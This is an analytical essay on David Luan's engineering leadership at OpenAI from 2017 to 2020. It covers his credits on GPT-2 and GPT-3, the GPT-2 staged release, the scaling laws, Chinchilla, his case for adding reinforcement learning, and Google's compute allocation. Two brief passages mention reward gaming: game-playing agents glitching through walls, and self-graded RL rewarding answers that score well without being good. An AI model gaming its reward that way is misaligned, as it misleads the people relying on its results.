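# David Luan at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020: engineering leadership while GPT-2 and GPT-3 were built

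## What Luan did at OpenAI

David Luan led engineering at OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, from about the end of 2017 until September 2020. In that time OpenAI grew from a small non-profit with many separate projects into the maker of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. Luan then spent about a year at Google, co-founded the start-up Adept, and in late 2024 went to Amazon to run its laboratory for AI agents. In interviews he has attributed OpenAI's success to scaling, a few large bets, and organising research as engineering. His account is worth hearing because he was an insider, but he had a share in the success he describes, so it helps to know first how large that share was.

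A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses a huge body of text to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that its predictions improve. Researchers measure a model's size by its number of parameters. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, counted in arithmetic operations.

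In 2017, language models were a side interest at OpenAI. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others had founded the lab in December 2015, and its best-known work was in reinforcement learning (RL), where a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. One team was using RL to train a program to play the video game Dota 2.

### Arrival, title and teams

Luan came from computer vision. As a student he had founded Dextro, whose software recognised what was happening in a video in real time. Axon, the maker of Tasers and police body cameras, bought the company and made him a director of AI. In *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, Luan says he was about the 30th to 35th hire at OpenAI. On his second or third day, he says, Brockman and Sutskever told him "you should take over our directs", meaning the people who reported to them. The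 two founders wanted to go back to mostly technical work.

Sources differ on when Luan became vice-president of engineering. Masters of Scale's *David Luan*, a speaker biography, lists him in that role from 2017 to 2020. Lessie, a site of automatically generated profiles and a weak source, dates the vice-presidency from July 2018 to September 2020 and lists a post as director of engineering just before it. Both can be right if Luan joined as a director late in 2017 and was promoted the next summer. That would also fit his own estimate that he led engineering at OpenAI for two and a half to three years, whereas a start in July 2018 would leave only 26 months.

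One of Luan's own answers casts some doubt on a winter start. The Latent Space hosts asked whether he had overlapped with the first GPT, which OpenAI published in June 2018, and he said "I actually don't quite remember"; he thought he was joining at about that time. Someone who had been running the engineers since the winter might be expected to remember. His hire number is also from memory, and it looks low for a lab that was two years old by the end of 2017 and had several big projects going. The year he left is better supported, since LittleSis' *David Luan*, an entry in a database of influential people, also gives 2020.

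Masters of Scale lists Luan's responsibilities as fundamental research, language, supercomputing, RL, safety and policy. The notes to another podcast, 20VC's *Why Foundation Model Performance is Not Diminishing But The Models Are Commoditising* (2024), have nearly the same list and wording. Both probably drew on the same biography, in which case the second adds little evidence.

There is better evidence that Luan oversaw supercomputing. He told Latent Space that this team was one of his, that Christopher Berner ran it and that Scott Gray worked on it. The GPT-3 paper lists both men as authors and credits Berner with optimising OpenAI's computing clusters and Gray with writing fast code for its graphics chips. Since Berner ran the team, "oversaw" probably means here that Luan was in the layer of management above him.

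### Which models he worked on

Both biographies say that Luan or his teams shipped GPT, CLIP (which matches images with captions) and DALL-E (which draws images from written descriptions). Latent Space's introduction credits his team with GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The published credits are much more specific.

| Model | Made public | Luan in the published credits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | Not among the four authors |
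| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Fourth of six authors |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Not among the 31 authors; thanked in the acknowledgements |
| Image GPT | 2020 | Sixth of seven authors |
| CLIP | January 2021 | Not an author |
| DALL-E | January 2021 | Not an author |

Luan's involvement is clearest for GPT-2. He is listed as an author on the paper, and OpenAI's announcement thanks him and his colleague Rewon Child "for their work on GPT-2" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Luan says he helped Alec Radford, the researcher behind the GPT line, to get the paper out. He calls it "the last paper that I even got to really touch" before building a research organisation took over his time.

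Image GPT seems inconsistent with that. *Generative Pretraining From Pixels* (Chen, Radford and colleagues, 2020) describes a transformer trained to predict images pixel by pixel, much as GPT-2 predicts words. It lists Luan as an author, and it came out more than a year after GPT-2. He may have forgotten it, but more likely his part was small or managerial and he does not count that as touching a paper.

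Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) thank Luan "for initial support in scaling up this project" in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The paper ends with an unusually detailed list of contributions. Dario Amodei designed and led the research, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish predicted early on that a giant language model would keep improving, and seven people built the large models and the infrastructure to train them. Luan was still vice-president when the paper came out, but he is not one of its 31 authors. "Initial support" seems to mean real help with people and machines at the start, which matches his own statement that he had moved from papers to management by then.

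CLIP and DALL-E are harder to credit to him. OpenAI announced them in January 2021, about four months after he had gone to Google. Projects of that size begin well before they are announced, and DALL-E follows on from Image GPT, so people who had reported to Luan may well have started both while he was there. But saying "his teams shipped" them is a stretch, because someone else led those teams by then. GPT-1 may have come too early to credit to him. He had been at OpenAI for about half a year when it came out, if he started on the earlier of the two possible dates, and he cannot say whether he overlapped with it at all.

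Similarly, Luan's own use of "we" doesn't necessarily mean he took part in the work. In a February 2025 podcast interview (transcribed as *David Luan*, 2025), he recalls how "we" used RL to play Flash games, small games that ran in web browsers. OpenAI launched Universe, its platform for that kind of work, in December 2016, a year before he arrived. He may have worked on a later stage of it, or he may mean the lab.

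### The pitch to Microsoft

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Luan told Latent Space that he, Altman and OpenAI's chief financial officer flew to Seattle for the last meeting before the deal. They met Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, and Amy Hood, its chief financial officer. Luan gave a live demonstration of GPT-2 and presented the technical slides, which covered OpenAI's research portfolio and its path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a model that can do anything a person can do on a computer.

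The second job worried him. OpenAI had produced a "slightly bigger version" of GPT-2 only a day or two before the flight. Engineers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and Luan had learned that behavior he could rely on in one checkpoint might be gone in the next. He had prepared examples that he knew would work, but after those he had to let Nadella and Scott type whatever they liked. He says the thought of it kept him up all night.

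The story is plausible, but Luan is its only source. He gives no date, and it is unclear whether the new version was bigger than the 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 or just bigger than the copy he had been rehearsing with. Latent Space's introduction says that the demonstration "resulted in" Microsoft's first billion dollars of investment, but Luan claims less in the transcript. A final meeting with three top executives usually comes when a deal is nearly done, so the demonstration could perhaps have lost OpenAI the investment more easily than won it.

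If Luan's account is right, the episode does show his standing at OpenAI, because Altman took him along as the person to explain the company's science to its biggest prospective backer.

### The staged release of GPT-2

The public had to wait longer to use the full model. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it released only the smallest version and code for generating text with it, withholding the full model, the training code and the training data. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI knew that other groups could build the same thing, but hoped to limit how many did at first and give researchers time to discuss what to do. It called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

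It then released the model in steps over nine months. (OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters; the table has its later count.)

| Date in 2019 | Size released | What came with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 February | 124 million | Paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and part of the training data; the two larger models went to selected partners |
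| August | 774 million | A technical report and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Code, the full model and a program for detecting its output |

In May, OpenAI judged the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full model, and thought many groups could already train something as capable. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters.

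By then, OpenAI's research partners at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI thought a useful detector of machine-written text would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, but existing methods were accurate only in the low to mid 90s.

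The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the final step, the release of the full model, to 5 November. OpenAI published its findings alongside the model, some of which did not support releasing it. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that GPT-2 could generate propaganda for any of four ideologies after further training on extremist texts. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

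On the other hand, readers in the Cornell study rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. The previous increase in size, from 355 to 774 million parameters, had raised the score by 0.65. OpenAI had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weaker evidence than the ratings, since the public had only had the smaller models and OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. Other groups had meanwhile released larger models, so withholding this one would have protected little. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

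People argued about the decision from the first day. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which the teaching organisation fast.ai published on 15 February, made a case for releasing the model because few people had done so carefully, but did not say which side was right. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* sided with OpenAI. It answered the objection that Photoshop had not ruined photography by arguing that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

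Later writers mostly treat the release as a useful but flawed precedent. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes it as an attempt to gain time, and proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the developer picks its own examiners, who may fear losing access if they publish unflattering findings. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some still recommend staged release, but that it can fail quickly. Stability AI tried a version of it with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the model leaked 12 days after the first hosted release.

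### Luan's part in safety and policy

If Luan oversaw safety and policy, the GPT-2 release should show signs of his involvement, and it shows a few faint ones. He was not among the seven people who signed the February announcement, but he is the last of eight names on the May update, which introduced staged release and sharing with partners as OpenAI's two methods. He put his name to the policy, but nothing in the credits suggests that he devised it. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, signed both documents.

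In February 2019, as vice-president of engineering, Luan warned in *Wired* that a person with bad intentions could use GPT-2 to produce convincing fake news, according to The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?* This was OpenAI's position, and Luan seems to have said little else publicly about safety or policy in those years. When the Latent Space hosts asked him in 2024 for an underappreciated story about GPT-2 or GPT-3, he talked about writing the GPT-2 paper and the trip to Seattle, not about the release.

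## Scaling: what GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed

Scaling, the first of Luan's three explanations, means giving a language model more parameters, training text and compute while leaving its design nearly unchanged. If engineers also redesigned the model, nobody could tell whether the new design or the larger scale had improved it.

OpenAI changed little besides the models' size. GPT-1 was a stack of 12 transformer layers, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). For GPT-2, OpenAI rearranged a few steps inside each layer and let the model read 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time instead of 512. GPT-3 could read 2,048. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), GPT-3's design otherwise differed from GPT-2's only in its attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens each layer takes into account.

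### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

The amounts of text for GPT-2 and GPT-3 in this table come from *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of a workshop on GPT-3. OpenAI gave GPT-1's compute when it announced the model in 2018.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Compute, in operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1 | About 117 million | About 7,000 unpublished books | About 8 × 10^19 |
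| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 40 gigabytes of web pages | Not published |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 570 gigabytes, mostly web pages | About 3.15 × 10^23 |

Anyone can work out the last figure from two published numbers. To predict one token, a network does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so:

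compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 operations

A machine doing 10^15 operations a second would need ten years for that. It is about 3,800 times GPT-1's compute, or nearly 12 doublings.

The three models differ in training text as well as size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Brown and colleagues made a better comparison within the GPT-3 project by training eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all on 300 billion tokens. The smallest had 12 layers, like GPT-1, each 768 numbers wide, and the largest had 96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide. A transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, which comes to 174 billion for the largest version, so nearly all of GPT-3's extra size came from using more and wider layers of the same design.

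### What the scaling laws predict

Researchers score a language model's predictions by its loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities over every token in a test text. A lower loss means better predictions. GPT-3's loss was about 1.73, which corresponds to a typical probability of 18% for the right token.

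In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues) showed that loss follows a power law, falling as parameters, data or compute grow. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, and the network's exact depth or width made little difference. Luan was not among the paper's ten authors, all of whom had worked on it at OpenAI.

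The GPT-3 paper has a curve of the same kind:

loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048

Here C is compute, measured in days of work by a machine that does 10^15 operations a second. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 such days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. The earlier trend continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute with only small deviations.

A claim Luan made in 2024 can be tested against this curve. According to Recall's *Why Nvidia Will Enter the Model Space* (2024), a machine-made summary of his June interview with 20VC, he argued that each added GPU (the chip used for training) brings a smaller gain than the one before, but each doubling of GPUs brings a predictable and consistent gain. In 20VC's own notes, he strongly disagreed that models had reached diminishing returns.

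Under the formula, doubling compute (C) multiplies the loss by 2^−0.048, or 0.967, a cut of about 3.3% from any starting point. Adding a fixed amount of compute reduces the loss less as the total grows. Going from 100 units to 101 cuts it by about 0.05%, while going from 1,000 to 1,001 cuts it by about 0.005%.

But each doubling of compute costs twice as much as the last, and halving the loss would take about 21 doublings, or nearly two million times the compute. The people who spoke of diminishing returns were measuring the gain per dollar, while Luan was measuring it per doubling, so they could be describing the same curve. Each doubling also cuts the loss by the same percentage, so the absolute gain shrinks. Doubling from C = 1 lowers the loss by 0.084, and doubling from GPT-3's level lowers it by 0.057.

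No agreed theory explains the pattern. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the reason for the power law unclear. Anyone who paid for a much larger model in 2020 was therefore betting that the observed trend would continue.

### The correction of 2022

OpenAI was right about scaling but probably got the balance between model size and training data wrong. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that parameters should grow as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27, where C is compute, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats these figures. With ten times the compute, a lab following them would build a model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

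Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, revised this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, both should roughly triple. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, compared with 60% for Gopher.

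Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 on fewer than two. At Chinchilla's ratio, OpenAI would have used GPT-3's compute to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. GPT-3 was therefore more than three times as large as it needed to be, but it worked well enough to change the field.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula with a floor, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

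loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is a floor that no model can get below, because people might have written something else. The losses in the two papers are not comparable, because the test text differs from OpenAI's. If a lab balances N and D well, each doubling of compute removes about a tenth of the loss above the floor. That is still a steady return in Luan's sense, but as the loss nears the floor, each tenth removed is a shrinking share of the total loss.

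### Predictable loss, less predictable abilities

GPT-3 attracted attention because it could do tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training, which researchers call few-shot learning. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4% this way, up from the previous record of 68%. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance.

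*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows GPT-3's average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rising fairly smoothly with model size, and faster when the prompt contained examples. Individual abilities could improve much more abruptly. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solved about half of two-digit addition and subtraction problems and at most 10% of harder ones. The full model solved every two-digit addition problem and 80% of the three-digit ones, although there was no unusual drop in loss between the two sizes.

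Luan makes the same distinction. According to Recall's summary of the June 2024 interview, he said that nobody could fully predict a model's abilities from its size. Another summary, *Why Foundation Model Performance is Not Diminishing But Models Are Commoditising* (2024), reports that he used three-digit arithmetic as his example.

He may have overstated how sudden the jumps are. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of them come from all-or-nothing marking. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get a whole three-digit answer right 12.5% of the time. If it improves to 90% per digit, it will get the whole answer right 73% of the time. Some abilities can also be forecast. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute.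 But that method needs smaller models that sometimes succeed, so it doesn't help much with an ability that none of them has yet.

### Why Luan thought prediction was not enough

Luan says he never expected scaling alone to lead to AGI. In the February 2025 podcast interview, he recalls that around 2020, when GPT-2 was out and GPT-3 was in training or just finished, people were unsure whether next-word prediction would be enough. He and some colleagues thought it would not be.

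His reason is that a language model lowers its loss by assigning high probability to text that people have already written. A discovery is not in that text, so the model is "penalized for discovering new knowledge". RL can make discoveries because it rewards whatever works, even if no one has done it before. Search can too, because a program works through many possible moves or solutions. Luan's main example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He also mentions OpenAI's programs for Flash games, which learned to finish levels by glitching through walls.

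But an RL program that starts with random parameters has no knowledge to build on. Luan thinks it would take far too long to rediscover human language by trial and error, let alone learn to file taxes. He therefore thinks a lab should first train a language model to learn what people already know, then use RL to go beyond it.

AlphaGo supports this conclusion better than Luan's account suggests, because DeepMind trained it on human games before improving it through RL. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, fits the conclusion less well, since it started from random play in 2017 and became stronger than the original. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games against itself. Nobody has a simulator like that for language or office work, so Luan's point about slow starts probably holds there.

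He calls the first stage behavioural cloning, or learning to act by copying recorded human behaviour. In the Latent Space interview, he describes debating a Berkeley professor who thought that building AGI would require as much computation as evolution had used. Luan answered that "you can behavioral clone everything humans already know". He also saw a weakness of copying in early models. Asked to order a pizza, he says, such a model "just cosplays being a Domino's Pizza rep", imitating the conversation with no way to place the order.

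The second stage requires a definition of success, which is easy to give for a proof or a piece of code and hard for legal advice. Luan proposes having the model grade its own answers, because he finds that models are better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. RL then has the model try repeatedly until its answers get good grades. If the model grades poorly, training could reward answers that get good grades without being good.

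### Did he think so in 2020?

The earliest public record of the view is a talk Luan gave in August 2022, when he was running Adept, at an event held by the investment firm Greylock. Motamedi published the transcript that September in *Words into Action* (2022). (Greylock's rebroadcast, *Adept CEO David Luan and Stanford's Percy Liang* (2024), gives the month of the recording.) Luan said that "true creativity means being able to discover new knowledge", that better training only gave a better model of the training data, and that models would need to gather information and try things out. This is the first half of his later argument. He only hinted at the second half, since he did not say in that passage that RL was the way to do it.

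In early 2024 he told Latent Space outright that RL from scratch was "a pretty terrible way to get there quickly" and that the next step was to combine language models with the lessons of the RL period. The summaries agree that in June he said scaling alone would not solve reasoning and that models should practise in environments such as theorem provers. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, that September. Luan had therefore described the approach in public before o1 appeared, though by 2024 many other researchers expected something similar.

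Luan's recollection is the only evidence of his view in 2020 itself, but the GPT-3 paper makes it more believable. Its discussion of limitations says that scaling pure prediction would probably run into limits, and it lists fine-tuning with RL among the promising remedies. The paper's reasons differ from Luan's. It says that the training objective treats every token as equally important, and that useful systems need to pursue goals and not just make predictions. Still, someone at OpenAI in May 2020 could easily have held the view Luan remembers, and he probably shared it with a good part of the lab.

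### An objection to the first premise

The weakest step in Luan's argument is his claim that prediction penalises new knowledge "by definition". Training lowers the probability of wrong continuations of the texts in the training set, but it does not penalise correct answers to questions that are not in those texts. A model with limited capacity also cannot memorise everything, so it often does better by learning the rule behind the examples, which it can then apply to new cases.

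Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17. GPT-3 got 80% of the additions right, so it must have computed most of the answers.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) is hard to reconcile with Luan's premise. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the other methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. If he is right, a model may already be able to find new things after that first stage of training.

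A weaker version of Luan's premise still holds. Those particular addition problems were missing from GPT-3's training data, but people already knew how to add. When a question has a common wrong answer and a right answer that nobody has discovered, a good predictor of human text should favour the common one, and nothing in pretraining encourages the model to look for the other. That is reason enough to add RL, even if "penalized" is too strong a word.

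### The loss data of 2026

Pachocki's post of 22 November 2026 also contains the best public evidence on whether pretraining still improves models. It gives the loss, which it calls log-perplexity, of OpenAI's models after pretraining, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model.

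In an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss data (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This supports Luan's general position, because pretraining was still producing gains in 2024, as he said then. It does not directly test his claim about doublings, because OpenAI plotted loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute.

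If the GPT-3 curve applied here, compute would have doubled less than once a year in the slow stretch and five or six times a year in the fast stretch, which is about a 50-fold annual increase. These figures are only rough illustrations, because the formula comes from other text and a much older way of training. But 50-fold growth is implausible enough to suggest that OpenAI also found methods that get better results from the same compute, whereas Luan's rule assumes that the method stays the same.

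gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, gw argues, and then fixed the problem, applied two years of saved-up research and put its waiting compute to use. On this account the slow years are no evidence against steady returns, since OpenAI wasn't doing much doubling. It would take the compute figures to confirm that.

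Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and later co-founded Anthropic, published the company's loss curve on 4 December, and it also falls over time. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the RL stage that follows.

There is now some evidence of how much that second stage adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability index and o3 scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to RL. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Among those with equal pretraining loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the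 open-weight frontier, where pretraining was improving too.

Both results support Luan's advice to add RL to a language model, but they lend less support to his reason for it. Raschka thinks pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training lets the model access it, which would produce the same gains without RL discovering anything. The new mathematics is a better example of what Luan had in mind, but OpenAI's recent models go through both stages, and Pachocki gives most of the credit to pretraining.

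## Large bets: concentrating people and compute

A lab that trusts the scaling laws still has to decide which project gets the compute. Luan's second explanation for OpenAI's success is that it made a few large bets, each a decision to put much of the lab's people and compute behind one scientific goal. This decision is separate from how the chosen team organises its work, since a lab could give half its chips to a badly run project.

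Luan told Latent Space that as a research leader he saw himself as "a little bit of a portfolio allocator". He thought a lab that backed many ideas would never give any of them enough people or machines, so he considered it his job to persuade very good researchers to gather around a few ideas and finish them. As results came in, he moved resources towards whatever was working and began to break up projects that weren't.

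He also wanted OpenAI to have a technical identity. When he arrived, he says, it risked being just a smaller Google Brain (Google's AI research group), or a job for people in San Francisco who didn't want to commute to Mountain View or move to London. Google Brain did bottom-up research: scientists there chose their own problems and collaborators. Luan pushed OpenAI to "leave some room for that" but to put most of its effort into a few big scientific results, whether or not the methods were novel.

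### The argument about Google

Luan's main evidence is that Google didn't build GPT-3 first. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Google had invented the transformer, had more compute than OpenAI, and employed Noam Shazeer, who wanted to train a model with a trillion parameters.
2. Google Brain shared out its chips through an internal market, which made it very hard for anyone to assemble enough of them for a giant job.
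3. OpenAI concentrated its people and chips on a few projects, GPT-3 among them.
4. OpenAI therefore got there first, with less to work with.

The market was the Brain Credit Marketplace, where researchers received credits and spent them on chips at prices that depended on supply and demand. Luan says anyone who wanted to run a giant job first had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. Those colleagues might have refused because each would be dropping a paper of their own to become one of many authors on someone else's. A manager could have avoided this problem by giving one team a large budget. Luan thinks that if Google had given Shazeer half of its TPUs, the AI chips it designs, "they would have destroyed us".

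Luan says he woke up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, because he thought Shazeer was probably doing the same research and would get there sooner. He remembers thinking "please just like let this model finish".

In August 2025 he described the same years more happily, telling Heath in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, an interview for The Verge, that "every day was just so much fun" and that there was none of today's pressure. He can't have meant "every day" literally in both accounts, but each could be true of a different part of a job that lasted nearly three years.

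### What Google was training

Luan is right about Google's head start. Shazeer co-wrote the transformer paper with seven others. He also co-wrote *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (Liu, Saleh and colleagues, 2018), which described the decoder-only transformer that GPT uses and came out in January 2018, five months before GPT-1. Google's advantage in compute had probably narrowed by 2020, though, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided after its investment.

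The chip market is the first weak point in the explanation, because Google kept training very large models when it supposedly couldn't. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, published by Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues in January 2017, describes a network with up to 137 billion parameters. The network was sparse, meaning that it contained many sub-networks, called experts, and sent each token to only a few of them. It could therefore have a huge number of parameters without needing a matching amount of compute. Results improved up to 68 billion parameters but worsened at 137 billion, possibly because the model had become too sparse.

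Three more large models appeared around the time of GPT-3. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues trained T5 for *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues built the chatbot Meena, described in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). Lepikhin, Lee, Shazeer and colleagues trained a sparse translation model for *GShard* (2020).

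| Model | Made public | Parameters | Purpose | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse network | January 2017 | Up to 137 billion | Predicting text | Up to 128 GPUs |
| T5 | October 2019 | 11 billion | Many language tasks, after further training on each | About 3.3 × 10^22 operations |
| Meena | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | Conversation | 2,048 TPU cores for 30 days |
| GShard | June 2020 | 600 billion | Translating 100 languages into English | 2,048 TPU cores for 4 days |

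GShard appeared a month after GPT-3 and had more than three times as many parameters, but it was sparse, using only some of them on each input, and took only four days to train. T5 is a fairer comparison because it used all its parameters on every input, as GPT-3 did. It was seven times the size of GPT-2, so in late 2019 Google had published a larger model than OpenAI had. Training GPT-3 then took about ten times as much compute as training T5.

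Meena is the hardest case for Luan's argument. It was a small model, but it trained on about 10 trillion tokens, counting repeats. At six operations per parameter per token, that took about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, or half of GPT-3's compute. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because some of the tokens went through only a small part of the network. With that much compute, Google could have trained a model of nearly 90 billion parameters on as many tokens as GPT-3 was trained on. By 2019, someone at Google had evidently secured enough chips for a very large training run and used them to make a modest-sized chatbot very good at conversation.

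By the dates he gave Heath, Luan was at OpenAI until the middle of 2020 and then at Google, so he saw the chip market from the inside only after GPT-3 was finished. The market may have worked the same way in 2019, but he is inferring that.

Google Brain also completed a very large training run soon afterwards. Luan says the effort he led there trained PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which works out to eight times GPT-3's compute. Perhaps managers overrode the market, or perhaps it was much easier to persuade 20 colleagues to back a big language model once people had seen what GPT-3 could do. Either way, Google could overcome the obstacle of the market when enough people wanted to.

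The market probably made it harder to concentrate people and compute, but I think what Google's teams were trying to build mattered more. They wanted a translator, a chatbot and a careful comparison of training methods, and they produced all three. OpenAI had a scaling law for plain text prediction, and bet that one big predictor would be useful for nearly everything.

### How Google's own leaders explain it

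In February 2026 the hosts of Latent Space put Luan's account of the compute quotas to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who said he "would somewhat agree with that". Dean had written a one-page memo saying that "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources". Google Brain had a language model effort, other teams there and in Google Research were working on models that also handled images, and DeepMind had its own projects. Dean wanted a single effort with the best people and all the compute, and that effort became Gemini.

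Luan complains about individual researchers competing for chips inside Google Brain, while Dean complains about whole teams and two rival laboratories doing overlapping work. Dean's DeepMind examples, Chinchilla and Flamingo, date from 2022, so they can't explain what happened in 2020. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* (2026), Shazeer agrees that building one massive model means pooling people and compute. Dean and Shazeer both helped lead Gemini, so they have their own reasons to think pooling was the right decision.

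Dean and Shazeer both believed in large networks. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* (2025), Dean told Patel about an early Google Brain network that ran on 16,000 processor cores and was probably 50 times bigger than any before it. Its results persuaded him to keep scaling up. Shazeer recalled that early neural language models had struck him as "the best problem in the world", because the task was simple to state and the training text was nearly unlimited.

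Another common explanation is that Google was afraid to release what it had. Luan told Heath that Meena, which Google later developed into LaMDA, was "basically ChatGPT before ChatGPT", but only Google employees could use it. Shazeer left in 2021 to found a chatbot company and said in a 2023 interview that big companies face too much brand risk to launch anything fun. According to CNBC, Dean told staff in December 2022 that Google had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because wrong answers would damage its reputation.

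Acquired (2025), a podcast on company histories, adds a commercial motive, since a chatbot would have earned far less than Google's search advertising. But Google could evidently commit enormous resources to a language model that made money. According to the podcast, Shazeer and a colleague, Georges Harik, dropped their other work in the early 2000s to build language models, against the advice of many colleagues. One of the results, called Phil, helped match advertisements to web pages, and by the middle of the decade it was apparently using 15% of Google's data-centre capacity.

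Google's caution about products explains why the public could use ChatGPT before any Google chatbot. It explains much less about GPT-3, because OpenAI first presented GPT-3 in a research paper, and Google published many research papers too. At most, Google had less reason to pay for a large language model if it didn't expect to release one.

### Dota 2 and the robot hand

If concentrating people and compute were enough, OpenAI's other large bets should also have paid off. The biggest before GPT-3 was OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2. Luan says the project "was going pretty hard" when he joined, so OpenAI was making large bets before he could have pushed for them.

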